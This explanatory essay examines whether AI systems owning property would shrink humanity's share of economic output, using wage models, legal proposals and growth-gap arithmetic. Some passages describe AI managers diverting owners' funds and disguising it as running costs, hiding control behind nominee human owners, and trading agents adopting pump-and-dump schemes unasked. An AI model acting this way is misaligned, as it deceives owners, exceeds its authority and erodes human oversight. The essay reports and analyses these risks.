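# Whether AI ownership of assets would dilute human claims on economic output

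## Where human claims on economic output come from

People receive nearly all of what the world economy produces today. Most adults work for pay, some own land, buildings or companies and live partly on the income, and many depend on a government, a relative or a charity. Economists have written at length about the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) could upset this arrangement by doing the work that people now sell. A less familiar possibility is that AI systems might own property themselves, keep what they earn and spend it on their own goals. Part of the economy's income would then belong to no human. The potential size of that part, and its consequences for people whose labour no longer earns a living, depend first on how people get their claims on output now.

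### Wages, property and transfers

People obtain output through wages, property income, and transfers. Wages, in the broad sense that statisticians use, include salaries, employers' contributions to benefit plans, and the part of a self-employed person's earnings that pays for her work rather than for her shop or tools. Property income consists of interest, dividends, rents, and the profits a firm retains on its owners' behalf. Transfers include state pensions, unemployment benefit, a parent's support of a child, and gifts.

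A transfer is income received without producing anything in exchange. It comes out of income that someone has already received as a wage or as a return on property, so a pension system funded by payroll taxes loses revenue when payrolls shrink. If wages fell to almost nothing, transfers could continue only by drawing on the income of property owners, whoever they were.

Most people's claim on economic output comes mainly from wages. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek describes labour as the main source of income for most people. He adds that it is also the scarce input that limits production and the main use of time for people of working age.

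The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for work; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In the United States it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released on 5 November (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). No quarter since the series began in 1947 has been lower. The share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

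The last decimal of the labor share deserves little weight because the figure gets revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second quarter at 52.9 percent in August, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised that to 52.8 a month later. A reading of 53.0 can be a record low only if the agency has since revised the second quarter back up. It matters more that the series covers only nonfarm business, which was about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, and leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing. The series also relies on an estimate for proprietors. The agency cannot observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay, so it assumes that she earns the same per hour as an employee in her sector.

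The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates labour income as a share of global GDP. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* explains that this measure also counts the labour income of the self-employed, but its wider coverage means it should not be compared directly with the American figure. The global share has fallen too. According to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), labour income rose by 53 percent over the two decades to 2024, five percentage points less than productivity. Dividing 1.53 by 1.58 gives a labour share about 3 percent below its starting level. The American share has fallen by a fifth since 1960, though that period is three times as long.

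### Dilution, with an example

Dilution, as used here, is a fall in the human share, the fraction of total wealth or income that belongs to human beings directly or through firms, funds and states. None of this decline in the labour share is dilution, because when people own the firms, the income that workers lose goes to other people and the human share does not change. The term comes from company finance, where a shareholder who buys none of a new issue of shares ends up with a smaller fraction of the company, but may still be richer if the company has grown.

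Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 pay for work and 40 go to capital. If AI systems do all the work, how much people receive depends on who owns the AI systems and the capital.

| Arrangement | Who receives the 60 paid for work | Who receives the 40 paid to capital | Human income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans own the AI systems and all capital | Humans, as owners of the AI systems | Humans | 100 |
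| AI systems keep their wages; humans own all capital | AI systems | Humans | 40 |
| AI systems keep their wages and own half the capital | AI systems | Humans 20, AI systems 20 | 20 |

The drop from 100 to 40 happens in the first year in which AI systems do the work and keep the pay, even if they save nothing and invest no better than people. A drop to 20 would normally take longer, because AI systems must first acquire half the capital, by saving from their wages or in some other way.

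The 60 and 40 are round numbers. With the latest American labour share, the three results would be 100, 47 and 23.5. A stronger reason for caution is that the change could alter the split itself. Competition among AI systems could push their wages down towards the cost of running them, and much of the 60 would then go to whoever owns the hardware and the power supply.

The human total also doesn't show how income is divided among people. In the first arrangement humans receive all the income, but a household that owned nothing and lived on wages receives none of it without a transfer. Income can therefore be severely concentrated among people even when the human share has not been diluted. In the last arrangement, a 25% tax on the 80 that AI systems receive would raise human income from 20 to 40, provided that a government could collect it and passed the money on to people.

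Human shares of wealth, income and consumption can diverge, and arguments about dilution go wrong when they treat these shares as interchangeable. In the last row of the table, humans own half of the capital but receive a fifth of the income. This is because a count of capital leaves out the earning power of an AI system that nobody owns, just as wealth statistics leave out a person's ability to work. When humans own the system, its earning power is counted as part of their capital.

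Humans' share of consumption can also differ from their share of income. Suppose humans spend all of their 20, while AI systems spend 30 of their 80 on their own goals and invest the other 50. Humans then account for 40 percent of the year's consumption, twice their share of income. But they add nothing to their capital that year while AI systems add 50, so the human share of wealth falls. Humans can therefore have a comfortable share of consumption today while their claim on later output shrinks.

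Human living standards can rise even as the human share of output falls. If output grew tenfold while the human share fell from 100 to 20 percent, human income would double. To keep human income level, output must grow by a factor equal to the inverse of the human share, which is 2.5 for a share of 40 percent and five for a share of 20 percent. Twice the income might not buy twice as much of what people need, since the prices of land and energy may not fall along with those of manufactured goods. Some of the worry about dilution has little to do with purchasing power and concerns gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state.

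### Why human labour might lose its value

The example assumes that AI does all the work. Most of the argument would still hold if human labour merely lost most of its value, so that wages no longer gave people a substantial claim on output.

Korinek's case for this premise in the NBER summary rests on scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the bottleneck and labour was cheap, because populations grew until the land could feed no more people. Industrialisation then let firms multiply machines at will, while the number of workers grew slowly. Labour became the bottleneck, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. If AI systems and robots could do what human workers do, firms could multiply labour at will too, and the scarcity that supported wages would disappear. The argument requires robots as well as software because it covers physical work as well as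 desk work.

Wages need not fall steadily as machines improve. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can rise for years and then collapse while there are still some tasks that machines can't do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task a person can. The model treats work as a range of tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time at an assumed rate. Automation pushes wages down by taking tasks away from workers, but it also pushes them up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do.

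A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the second force can win for a while and then lose. Let f be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the capacity of the machines and L the capacity of the workers. Each automated task gets K/f of machine capacity, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) of human capacity. Let output be the harmonic mean of these amounts, an average in which the scarcest task weighs most, so that plenty of one task makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. Then

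Y = 1 / (f²/K + (1 − f)²/L),

and the wage, which is what one more unit of human capacity adds to output, equals (1 − f)²Y²/L². With L = 1 and K = 4, both held constant, the results are these:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 55% | 3.60 | 2.62 | 73% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
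| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The wage peaks when machines can do a little over half of the tasks. By the time they can do 80 percent, the wage has fallen more than 60 percent from its peak, and so many workers are crowded into the remaining tasks that one more worker adds no more output than one more machine. Beyond this threshold, which is at f = K/(K + L), workers also do tasks that machines do, the two become interchangeable, and the formulas no longer apply.

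The threshold also explains how wages might recover. If automation stops at 80 percent and machine capacity grows from 4 to 19, the threshold moves up to 95 percent, workers are scarce again, and the wage climbs from 1 to about 7.4. If machines can do everything, no amount of new capital helps: the wage stays at 1, and the labour share falls to 5 percent when K reaches 19. (This arithmetic leaves out land and other inputs in fixed supply, whose scarcity could push the wage lower still.)

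Korinek and Suh simulate four cases in which capital accumulates. In the first, the gradual automation of past decades continues and wages keep rising. In the baseline AGI case, the complexity of human work has an upper limit, which machines reach within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation, and afterwards equal the return to capital while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. In the aggressive case, full automation takes 5 years and wages collapse after about 3. In the last case, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages collapse early here too, because automation has advanced faster than capital has accumulated, but they later rise above the return to capital and start growing again. Korinek therefore warns in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall even if full automation never comes.

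These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Korinek chose the 20 and 5 years to match the longer and shorter estimates of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. People disagree about whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit, and someone who believes in a long tail of tasks that need a person can accept the whole model and still expect wages to recover.

### The labour market of 2026

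Real hourly pay in American nonfarm business rose by 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, The Tribune reported, so current figures show no wage collapse. In September, employers had 7.5 million vacancies, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million.

Hiring looks weaker. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, which relays a *Fortune* report, states that employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, against 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September 2026, when unemployment was 4.2 percent. The economist Raymond Robertson points to automation and a shift of income towards capital. Mark Regets of the National Foundation for American Policy instead points to immigration policy. By his organisation's count, the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. Fewer arrivals would slow job growth even without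 AI, and would also keep unemployment low. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs during its adoption.

The record low in the labour share is not good evidence of displacement either. The share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August release, unit labour costs for the second quarter rose at an annual rate of 1.3 percent and prices at 7.0 percent. The share fell that quarter because prices rose faster than labour costs, while hours worked rose by 0.3 percent. High profits at firms that sell or use AI might have contributed, but these aggregate figures cannot show whether they did.

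Young workers may be especially exposed to AI, since many entry-level jobs consist of clerical tasks it can do. Youth unemployment in Northern America rose from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 9.8 percent in 2025, according to an ILO report summarised in dpa-AFX's *Youth Unemployment To Worsen As Jobs Exposed To AI Threat*. The ILO estimates that 6.1 percent of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in occupations highly exposed to AI. It also attributes the rise partly to slower growth and geopolitical tension, and its employment director, Sukti Dasgupta, called the direct impact of AI on jobs "still unclear".

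In a survey by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-listings company, 70 percent of economists expected AI to give productivity a modest to moderate boost over the next three years, and 4 percent expected a transformative one. But in Korinek and Suh's baseline case, the collapse would come well after those three years.

In their model, today's wages are also a poor guide to future wages. Real pay is rising more slowly than output per hour, which grew by 2.1 percent over the same year. The upper rows of the second table show the same pattern of rising wages and a falling labour share. So does much of the American record since 1960, most of it from before the current generation of AI. Falling real wages alongside very fast growth would be much stronger evidence for the collapse scenarios, but productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, close to the average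 of 2.1 percent since 1947.

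## How an AI system could come to own assets

AI ownership would reduce human income only if AI systems kept what they earned, and no AI system has a legal right to do that today. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, can already place orders and move money, but the money belongs to the person or company that deployed them. An AI system could come to keep its earnings by several routes, which differ in who would legally own the assets.

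| Route | Who would hold title | Who would decide how to spend | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-law rights for AI systems | The AI system | The AI system | Yes |
| A company without human owners | The company | AI managers, under any human supervision the law requires | Probably |
| Pay from a human-owned company | The company, and through it people | The AI system, up to the amount the owner allows | No |
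| Control without title | People | The AI system, in practice | No |

### Present law

Only a legal person can own property. Humans are legal persons, and so are corporations, which can own property, make contracts and sue in their own names. AI systems are not legal persons. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein describe them as the property of the companies that create them. If someone broke a promise to pay an AI system, the system could not sue.

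An AI system can control assets without legally owning them. Anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can send the wallet's contents anywhere, and the network does not check whether the sender is human. An AI agent with the key can therefore spend the money. But it cannot sue a supplier who takes payment and delivers nothing, and it has no legal claim to the money if its developer empties the wallet.

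Some American states have passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and expressly preventing them from owning property or serving as company directors. A bar on personhood alone does not stop an AI system from running a company that is itself a legal person, which may be why the Ohio bill mentions directors. Later legislatures could repeal any of these laws.

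An AI system can already manage assets that it does not own. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them below cost. The money belonged to the companies, so they bore the loss and would have kept any profit. The model is now several generations old, so the loss is weak evidence about what a current one could earn.

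### Private-law rights for AI systems

A legislature could let AI systems own property. The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose this for artificial general intelligence. They would grant such systems the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They think political rights, such as voting, are probably unnecessary.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal covers AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can pursue broad goals through long, complicated plans. A system would not need to be conscious to qualify. Salib and Goldstein rely on a comparison with corporations, which feel nothing but already have all of these rights. Corporations are also non-human agents whose goals can conflict with those of the people around them.

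The proposal relies mainly on contract rights. Suppose an AI system agrees to find a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use for its own project. Contract rights would let it enforce the agreement against the buyer. But the system's developer could then take the computing time away, so the system also needs property rights. It needs tort law, which lets victims sue for harm, in case somebody damages what it owns.

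Salib and Goldstein want these rights mainly for safety, since an AI system that profits from trade with people has something to lose by attacking them. They also expect the trade to create great wealth.

Some people who worry that AI systems may suffer would start with protective rights, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Salib and Goldstein think these rights would fail on their own, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring them as the systems grew more capable, and because they help AI systems only at people's expense. They argue that someone whose chief concern is AI suffering should still favour economic rights, which are easier to defend politically and do not require anyone to settle first what AI systems feel. Economic rights would also let a system buy what it wants, which protects it better when nobody knows what is good for it.

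Owning property would also make AI systems punishable. A fine cannot deter a system that owns nothing, and other sanctions would do little to deter one that already expects its developer to switch it off. Once a system has wealth and a future in which to use it, a court can threaten both. Salib and Goldstein therefore see private-law rights as the basis for legal duties on AI systems, including duties not to commit violence or fraud.

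One worry about giving AI systems contract rights is that they would use their contracts to build up power. Salib and Goldstein reply that the incentives to keep trading are robust, so wherever the rights would change a system's behaviour, the expected change is for the better. Their reply addresses violence, not dilution. An AI system that never harms anyone and honours every contract can still end up with a growing share of the world's wealth.

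How quickly AI systems came to own assets would depend on what people sold. Someone who rents computing hardware to an AI system still owns it at the end of the lease. If she sells the hardware to cover her living costs, the AI system gets the title and all later income from it. People who could still earn wages would have less need to sell. Salib and Goldstein are fairly hopeful that people could still earn wages even if AI systems did every valuable task better. They argue that an AI system's time could become so valuable that it would gain more by paying a person to do its low-value tasks than by doing them itself. That would make some trade worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that the pay would cover a person's rent.

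### A company without human owners

An AI system that is not a legal person could still run a company, which is a legal person and would hold title to the assets. In an ordinary company, this makes no difference to human claims on the profits, because they belong to the shareholders whoever manages the business. If the company has no shareholders, no person has a claim on its profits.

Some lawyers think existing American law already allows something close to AI ownership. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can control a legal entity through private arrangements. A founder sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. The founder, who is the only member, then withdraws. Under the model statute that many states have copied, a company dissolves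 after 90 days without members, so the scheme works only if the operating agreement can override that rule. Corporations would be harder to use, because Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, requires their directors to be human. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill in the *Financial Times* to create "non-human corporations". He described companies with no human staff, run by AI systems or machines that would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", according to a July report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). Several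 legal experts told CNA that no other country had passed a law creating a category for companies run by AI.

The bill, part of a general reform of company law, would require more human involvement than Milei's description suggests. Corporate lawyers told CNA that what the bill calls an "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the outcome. The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run partly as programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. DAOs are the bill's most autonomous form, but Stanciuc reports that a DAO would still need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations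 at formation.

Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text differently, concluding that it allowed boards made up of AI agents instead of people, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. That reading is hard to reconcile with a compulsory human administrator. The same article says that an AI program would not become a legal person under the bill; the company would have the rights, obligations and assets.

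The administrator affects the human share of economic output less than the shareholders do, because she answers for the company's conduct but has no claim on its profits beyond her fee. Suppose an automated company with no shareholders earns 10 million pesos before paying her fee of 1 million. Leaving taxes aside, the other 9 million stay in the company. That money is a fund without an owner if she can stop the company's AI managers from using it for their own purposes, but if she can't, or doesn't check, it is capital held by AI in practice, though not in law.

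The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari criticized the plan on other grounds, warning that giving AI too much power could weaken corporate accountability. The bill partly addresses this by making the company liable for damage its AI systems cause. But iProfesional reports that the parliamentary debate turned to what would happen if the damage exceeded the company's assets. The Buenos Aires researchers added that people too remote from the consequences of automated decisions have less reason to supervise those decisions.

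Milei's office defended the bill as a way to attract investors to Argentina, though it told CNA that no company or investment commitment was connected to the bill. That defence does not address Harari's point. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, called the proposal bold but thought that doing without people entirely would be "too wild a first step".

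The government has since moved towards its critics' position. Senate committee debate on the stalled bill resumed in August, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. Later that month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced an amendment that would require someone to take responsibility for an automated company. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), this rules out a company with no human participation. Bullrich spoke of responsible human beings, but El Día also reports that a legal person, such as a company, could fill the role. Unless the final wording requires a human being to be ultimately responsible, one automated company might be able to take responsibility for another.

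The bill has not become law, and a vote before 2027 looks unlikely. Milei called Congress into an extraordinary session from 1 to 31 December 2026 with eleven items on the agenda, and the company-law reform is not among those listed in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026). Both chambers may deal only with the listed items in such a session, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026), so Milei would have to add the reform to the agenda before either chamber could vote on it in December.

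### Pay from a human-owned company

People could keep legal title to all assets and still let AI systems have some of the income. The "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which Arbel and colleagues propose, would make this easier. It is a company that people own and AI systems run, and it can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Goldstein and Salib worked on both this proposal and private-law rights, but an A-corp's owners must be identifiable human beings, and a change of owner takes effect only when it is entered in a public record.

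A-corps are meant to make it possible to tell which AI system did what. An agent can copy itself, work through many short-lived helpers and then disappear, and a court cannot sensibly punish an agent it cannot identify. With an A-corp, the court only has to find the company. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can then act for the company. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as allowing one to read the network settings and another to spend up to $100. Each system presents its permission whenever it acts, and the bank or supplier checks that it covers the transaction. The record links any payment to the manager's key, and through it to the company and its owners.

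An A-corp's ownership of assets is meant to discipline the AI systems that manage it. Whatever its goals, an AI system needs money, energy and above all computing power, which it would get through the A-corp. If the company has to pay damages for a tort, its managers have fewer of these resources. The managers also have a reason to delegate only to systems that share their goals, because an unreliable system might waste or steal the assets. Companies that delegate badly eventually run out of money.

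Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive this process to pursue consistent goals, generally those of their senior AI managers. This creates a difficulty for the owners, who may want something else, such as dividends. Suppose an A-corp earns 100 in a year, and the owner takes 70 and lets the managers spend 30 on computing time for their own projects. She might do this because she thinks it is fair or expects better work in return. Either way, people own the whole company but receive 70 percent of its earnings.

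The managers could not save securely. If they left their allowance of 30 in the company, it would still belong to the owner, who could withdraw it or sell the company with the savings inside. With private-law rights, they could put the allowance in their own account and keep the income it earned. Adding property rights to an allowance therefore gives AI systems a growing stake in the income of later years, rather than only part of one year's income.

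Arbel and colleagues propose giving A-corp owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form. Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, although existing exceptions would still expose some of them to claims when their companies caused harm. Arbel and colleagues add that it may eventually be prudent to require anyone who deploys a capable AI agent to use an A-corp. If that happened, A-corps could come to hold a large part of the economy's assets, with people as the registered owners and AI systems making the daily decisions.

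### Control without title

An AI manager may also spend the owner's money in ways she never agreed to. In the A-corp design, a system with the full set of permissions could spend the company's assets freely, bind the company to contracts and settle its lawsuits. The company could not argue that the system had exceeded its authority, because every act carried out with the company's credentials is legally the company's own. An owner who disliked a payment could replace the manager, but she could not disown the payment as unauthorized.

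This problem can arise without A-corps. People use agents so that they don't have to make every decision themselves, and Arbel and colleagues point out that constant surveillance could cancel out the benefit of having an agent. Owners will therefore check only some decisions. Arbel and colleagues cite research in which AI agents trained to trade stocks adopted "pump-and-dump" strategies without being asked. The agents bought a share, drove up its price and sold it to latecomers. Shareholders face a similar problem with human executives, but the executives' pay is at least income to humans.

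Wealth statistics based on ownership records would not show an AI system diverting income from capital that people own. Suppose people own capital that yields 10 a year, and the AI system that manages it spends 3 on its own goals and records the spending as running costs. The human share of that wealth would still be 100 percent, although people could use only 7 of the 10.

An AI system might also find a person willing to act as owner on paper. American law makes this hard for outsiders to detect. The founder of a Delaware limited liability company need not name its owners in the certificate of formation, and the US Treasury currently exempts companies created in the United States from reporting who ultimately owns them. The public ownership record for A-corps would at least link each company to a named person, but it could not show whether that person really made the decisions.

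A chatbot called Truth Terminal has come closer than most AI systems to having money of its own. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, let it post on the social network X, where it asked for funds, and in July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an anonymous developer launched a joke cryptocurrency based on the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and supporters sent some of the tokens to a wallet associated with the bot. Within weeks the cryptocurrency had a total market value of more than $1 billion, and the small fraction in the wallet was worth over $1 million on paper.

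The bot is not a legal person, so it owned none of the assets, and Ayrey controlled the wallet. He has said he wants a non-profit to look after the bot and its assets until AI systems can hold rights of their own. A non-profit has no shareholders who could claim the money. If its charter required the trustees to spend according to the bot's wishes, and they did so, the bot would have most of the benefits of ownership under existing law.

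## How fast an AI-held share of wealth would grow

An AI system that acquired property by any of these routes would probably start with very little. Compound interest alone would not increase its share of the world's wealth, because people's property earns interest too. Suppose people own 99 units of wealth and AI systems own 1, and both earn 7 percent a year and reinvest all of it. After ten years, people own about 195 units and AI systems about 2, and the AI share is still 1 percent.

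In his essay *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the idea that if every owner reinvested everything, the world would grow and the distribution of resources would stay fixed. He concedes that history looks nothing like this, mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation. An investor with 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of world output, since most output goes to workers. Governments also tax her fortune, and it then passes to heirs and managers who have different goals.

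If machines did the work, nearly all income would go to owners of property, and an owner could appoint a machine manager that shared her goals and never died. Owners would then keep their shares of wealth for much longer. Any lasting difference between the growth rates of human-held and AI-held wealth would have more time to change each group's share of the total.

### The growth gap

Let H0 and A0 be human and AI-held wealth at the start. Suppose that they grow at constant rates gH and gA, after each side's spending. After t years, human wealth is H0e^(gH·t) and AI-held wealth is A0e^(gA·t). The human share of wealth is human wealth divided by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by human wealth gives

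h(t) = 1 / (1 + (A0/H0)e^(Dt)),

where D = gA − gH is the growth gap. The two sides own equal amounts when t = ln(H0/A0)/D. If AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, H0/A0 is 99 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, which gives the following illustrative figures:

| Growth gap | Human share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years until shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
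| 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% | Never |
| 3% | 98% | 96% | 83% | 153 |
| 5% | 97% | 89% | 40% | 92 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.4% | Under 0.001% | 23 |

The decline in the human share is easy to miss at first. With a gap of 5 percent, AI systems need 48 years to get from 1 to 10 percent of all wealth, but only another 44 to reach half. Starting with a tenth as much, 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, delays reaching half by only 46 years at a gap of 5 percent, and by 12 years at a gap of 20 percent.

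People could grow far richer even as their share of wealth shrinks. If human wealth grows at 5 percent a year and AI-held wealth at 10 percent, people would be 99 times as rich as at the start by the time their share fell to half.

The formula treats the gap as given and constant, but either assumption could be wrong. An owner's wealth grows by the return on property plus earnings from work, minus spending. A gap therefore requires a lasting difference between AI and human owners in returns, earnings or spending, or a transfer of wealth from one group to the other.

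### Could AI systems earn higher returns?

An AI system might invest better than a person, but people could hire an equally good AI system to manage their money. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that inequality would stop growing after full automation only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and avoided shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs. Access to the best AI advisers might equalise returns, but it would not equalise saving rates.

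Even with good advice, large investors tend to earn higher returns than small ones. Some investments have fixed costs that only a large fund can spread over enough money, and fast-growing private companies often accept money only from large investors. Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. AI systems with small holdings would therefore be at a disadvantage at first, and would benefit from this effect only if their wealth were concentrated in a few large funds.

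*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a possible "dual" economy in which transformative AI, defined as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, respects human property. People and AI both accumulate physical capital, but the AI-owned share tends towards 100 percent.

The result appears to depend on keeping two economies separate. People run a slow one with their own capital and labour, helped at most by AI tools, while AI systems run a fast one for themselves. If people could rent their capital to the fast economy, they would share in its returns. The result does not come from a difference in thrift, because the framework leaves people's saving preferences unspecified. Once AI can do all the work, physical capital such as computers and robots becomes the bottleneck in this framework and eventually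 earns nearly all income. That should favour its initial owners, who would be people.

Hiring AI managers costs money, however, and the effect on human wealth depends on where the fee goes. If people earned a return one percentage point lower than AI systems did, the AI share of wealth would take about 460 years to grow from 1 percent to half. If instead all capital earned the same return, but people paid AI managers 1 percent of their wealth every year and the managers reinvested the whole fee, it would take 68 years. Growth is faster in the second case because the fee adds to AI-held wealth as well as reducing human wealth, and at first it is large compared with what AI systems own.

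### Patience

Lower spending is a more plausible reason than better investing for AI-held wealth to keep growing faster than human wealth. People need food and housing, and most want to enjoy some of their wealth while they are alive. An AI system might have few uses for resources today and many later.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out what happens when some owners are more patient than others. He imagined families that live forever and discount future enjoyment at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 3 percent values next year's enjoyment about 3 percent less than this year's. A family saves now and spends more later if the interest rate is above its discount rate, and runs down its capital and goes into debt if the interest rate is below it. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident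 at the subsistence level", where bliss meant an income so high that more could add no enjoyment.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, gave the idea its modern form. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Because capital has diminishing returns in the model, the interest rate falls as patient households save, until it equals the discount rate of the most patient one. By then, the other households have spent what they owned, and the return is too low to make them save again. If AI systems were the patient owners and human wages had collapsed, people would have neither capital nor wages to live on.

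The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate stays constant instead of falling, households split into a group whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level and a group whose wealth grows without limit. A constant rate may be the better assumption for an automated economy, where a shortage of workers would not limit the use of extra machines. Anyone patient enough could then keep getting richer, but people even slightly less patient than AI systems would still see their share of wealth fall towards zero.

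#### Why the rate of return can drop out

The size of the gap depends on how much an owner values extra spending. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which doubling a person's spending adds the same amount to her well-being whether she started poor or rich. Under this assumption, an owner who lives entirely on property spends a fixed fraction of her wealth each year, equal to her discount rate ρ. This rule is the limit of a more general case that Ramsey solved.

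She follows this rule whatever return r she earns. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, which is a reason to spend less today. It also makes her richer over her whole life, which is a reason to spend more today. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly, so her wealth grows at r − ρ. If people and AI systems earn the same return, the growth gap is

D = (r − ρA) − (r − ρH) = ρH − ρA.

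Suppose people spend 4 percent of their wealth each year and AI systems spend 1 percent. At a return of 5 percent, human wealth grows at 1 percent a year and AI-held wealth at 4 percent. At a return of 20 percent, the rates are 16 and 19 percent. The gap is 3 percentage points in both cases, so AI-held wealth takes 153 years to equal human wealth in both. Explosive growth would therefore not speed up dilution caused by differences in spending. The gap would reach 20 percentage points only if the share of wealth people spend each year were 20 points higher than the share AI systems spend.

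This conclusion depends on both sides valuing extra spending similarly. In Ramsey's more general case, wealth grows at (r − ρ)/α, where α measures how fast the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises. Logarithmic utility has an α of 1. If someone with a higher α expects to be very rich later, extra money will matter little to her then, so she spends more of a high return now.

Suppose both sides have a discount rate of 1 percent, but α is 2 for people and 1 for AI systems. AI wealth then grows faster than human wealth by 2 percentage points a year at a return of 5 percent, and by 9.5 points at a return of 20 percent. It takes 230 years to equal human wealth in the slow economy and 48 in the fast one. Fast growth therefore does accelerate dilution if extra consumption loses value more quickly for people than for AI systems.

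Neither rule allows for needs that a person cannot postpone. Someone who has lost her wages and needs $30,000 a year would earn twice that from $300,000 invested at 20 percent, and would get steadily richer. With $100,000 at the same return, she would run out of money in about five and a half years. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. When people sell assets to cover their needs, the sale dilutes human ownership only if the buyer is an AI system.

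#### Would AI systems be patient?

In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel argued that selection could favor patience even if no developer made AI systems patient. The firms and AI agents that save the most and always want more would come to hold most of the wealth, even if they were rare at first.

Imas doubted that many owners would want wealth for its own sake. He thought people usually acquire enough for comfort and then seek admiration, which is why past tycoons built libraries. He also expected the return on new capital to fall once owners had as much as they wanted of what capital produces, which would encourage them to spend. But he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough. Trammell thought such exceptions had existed throughout history, but that heirs and foundations had dispersed their fortunes. An AI system that never dies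 would at least not leave its fortune to heirs.

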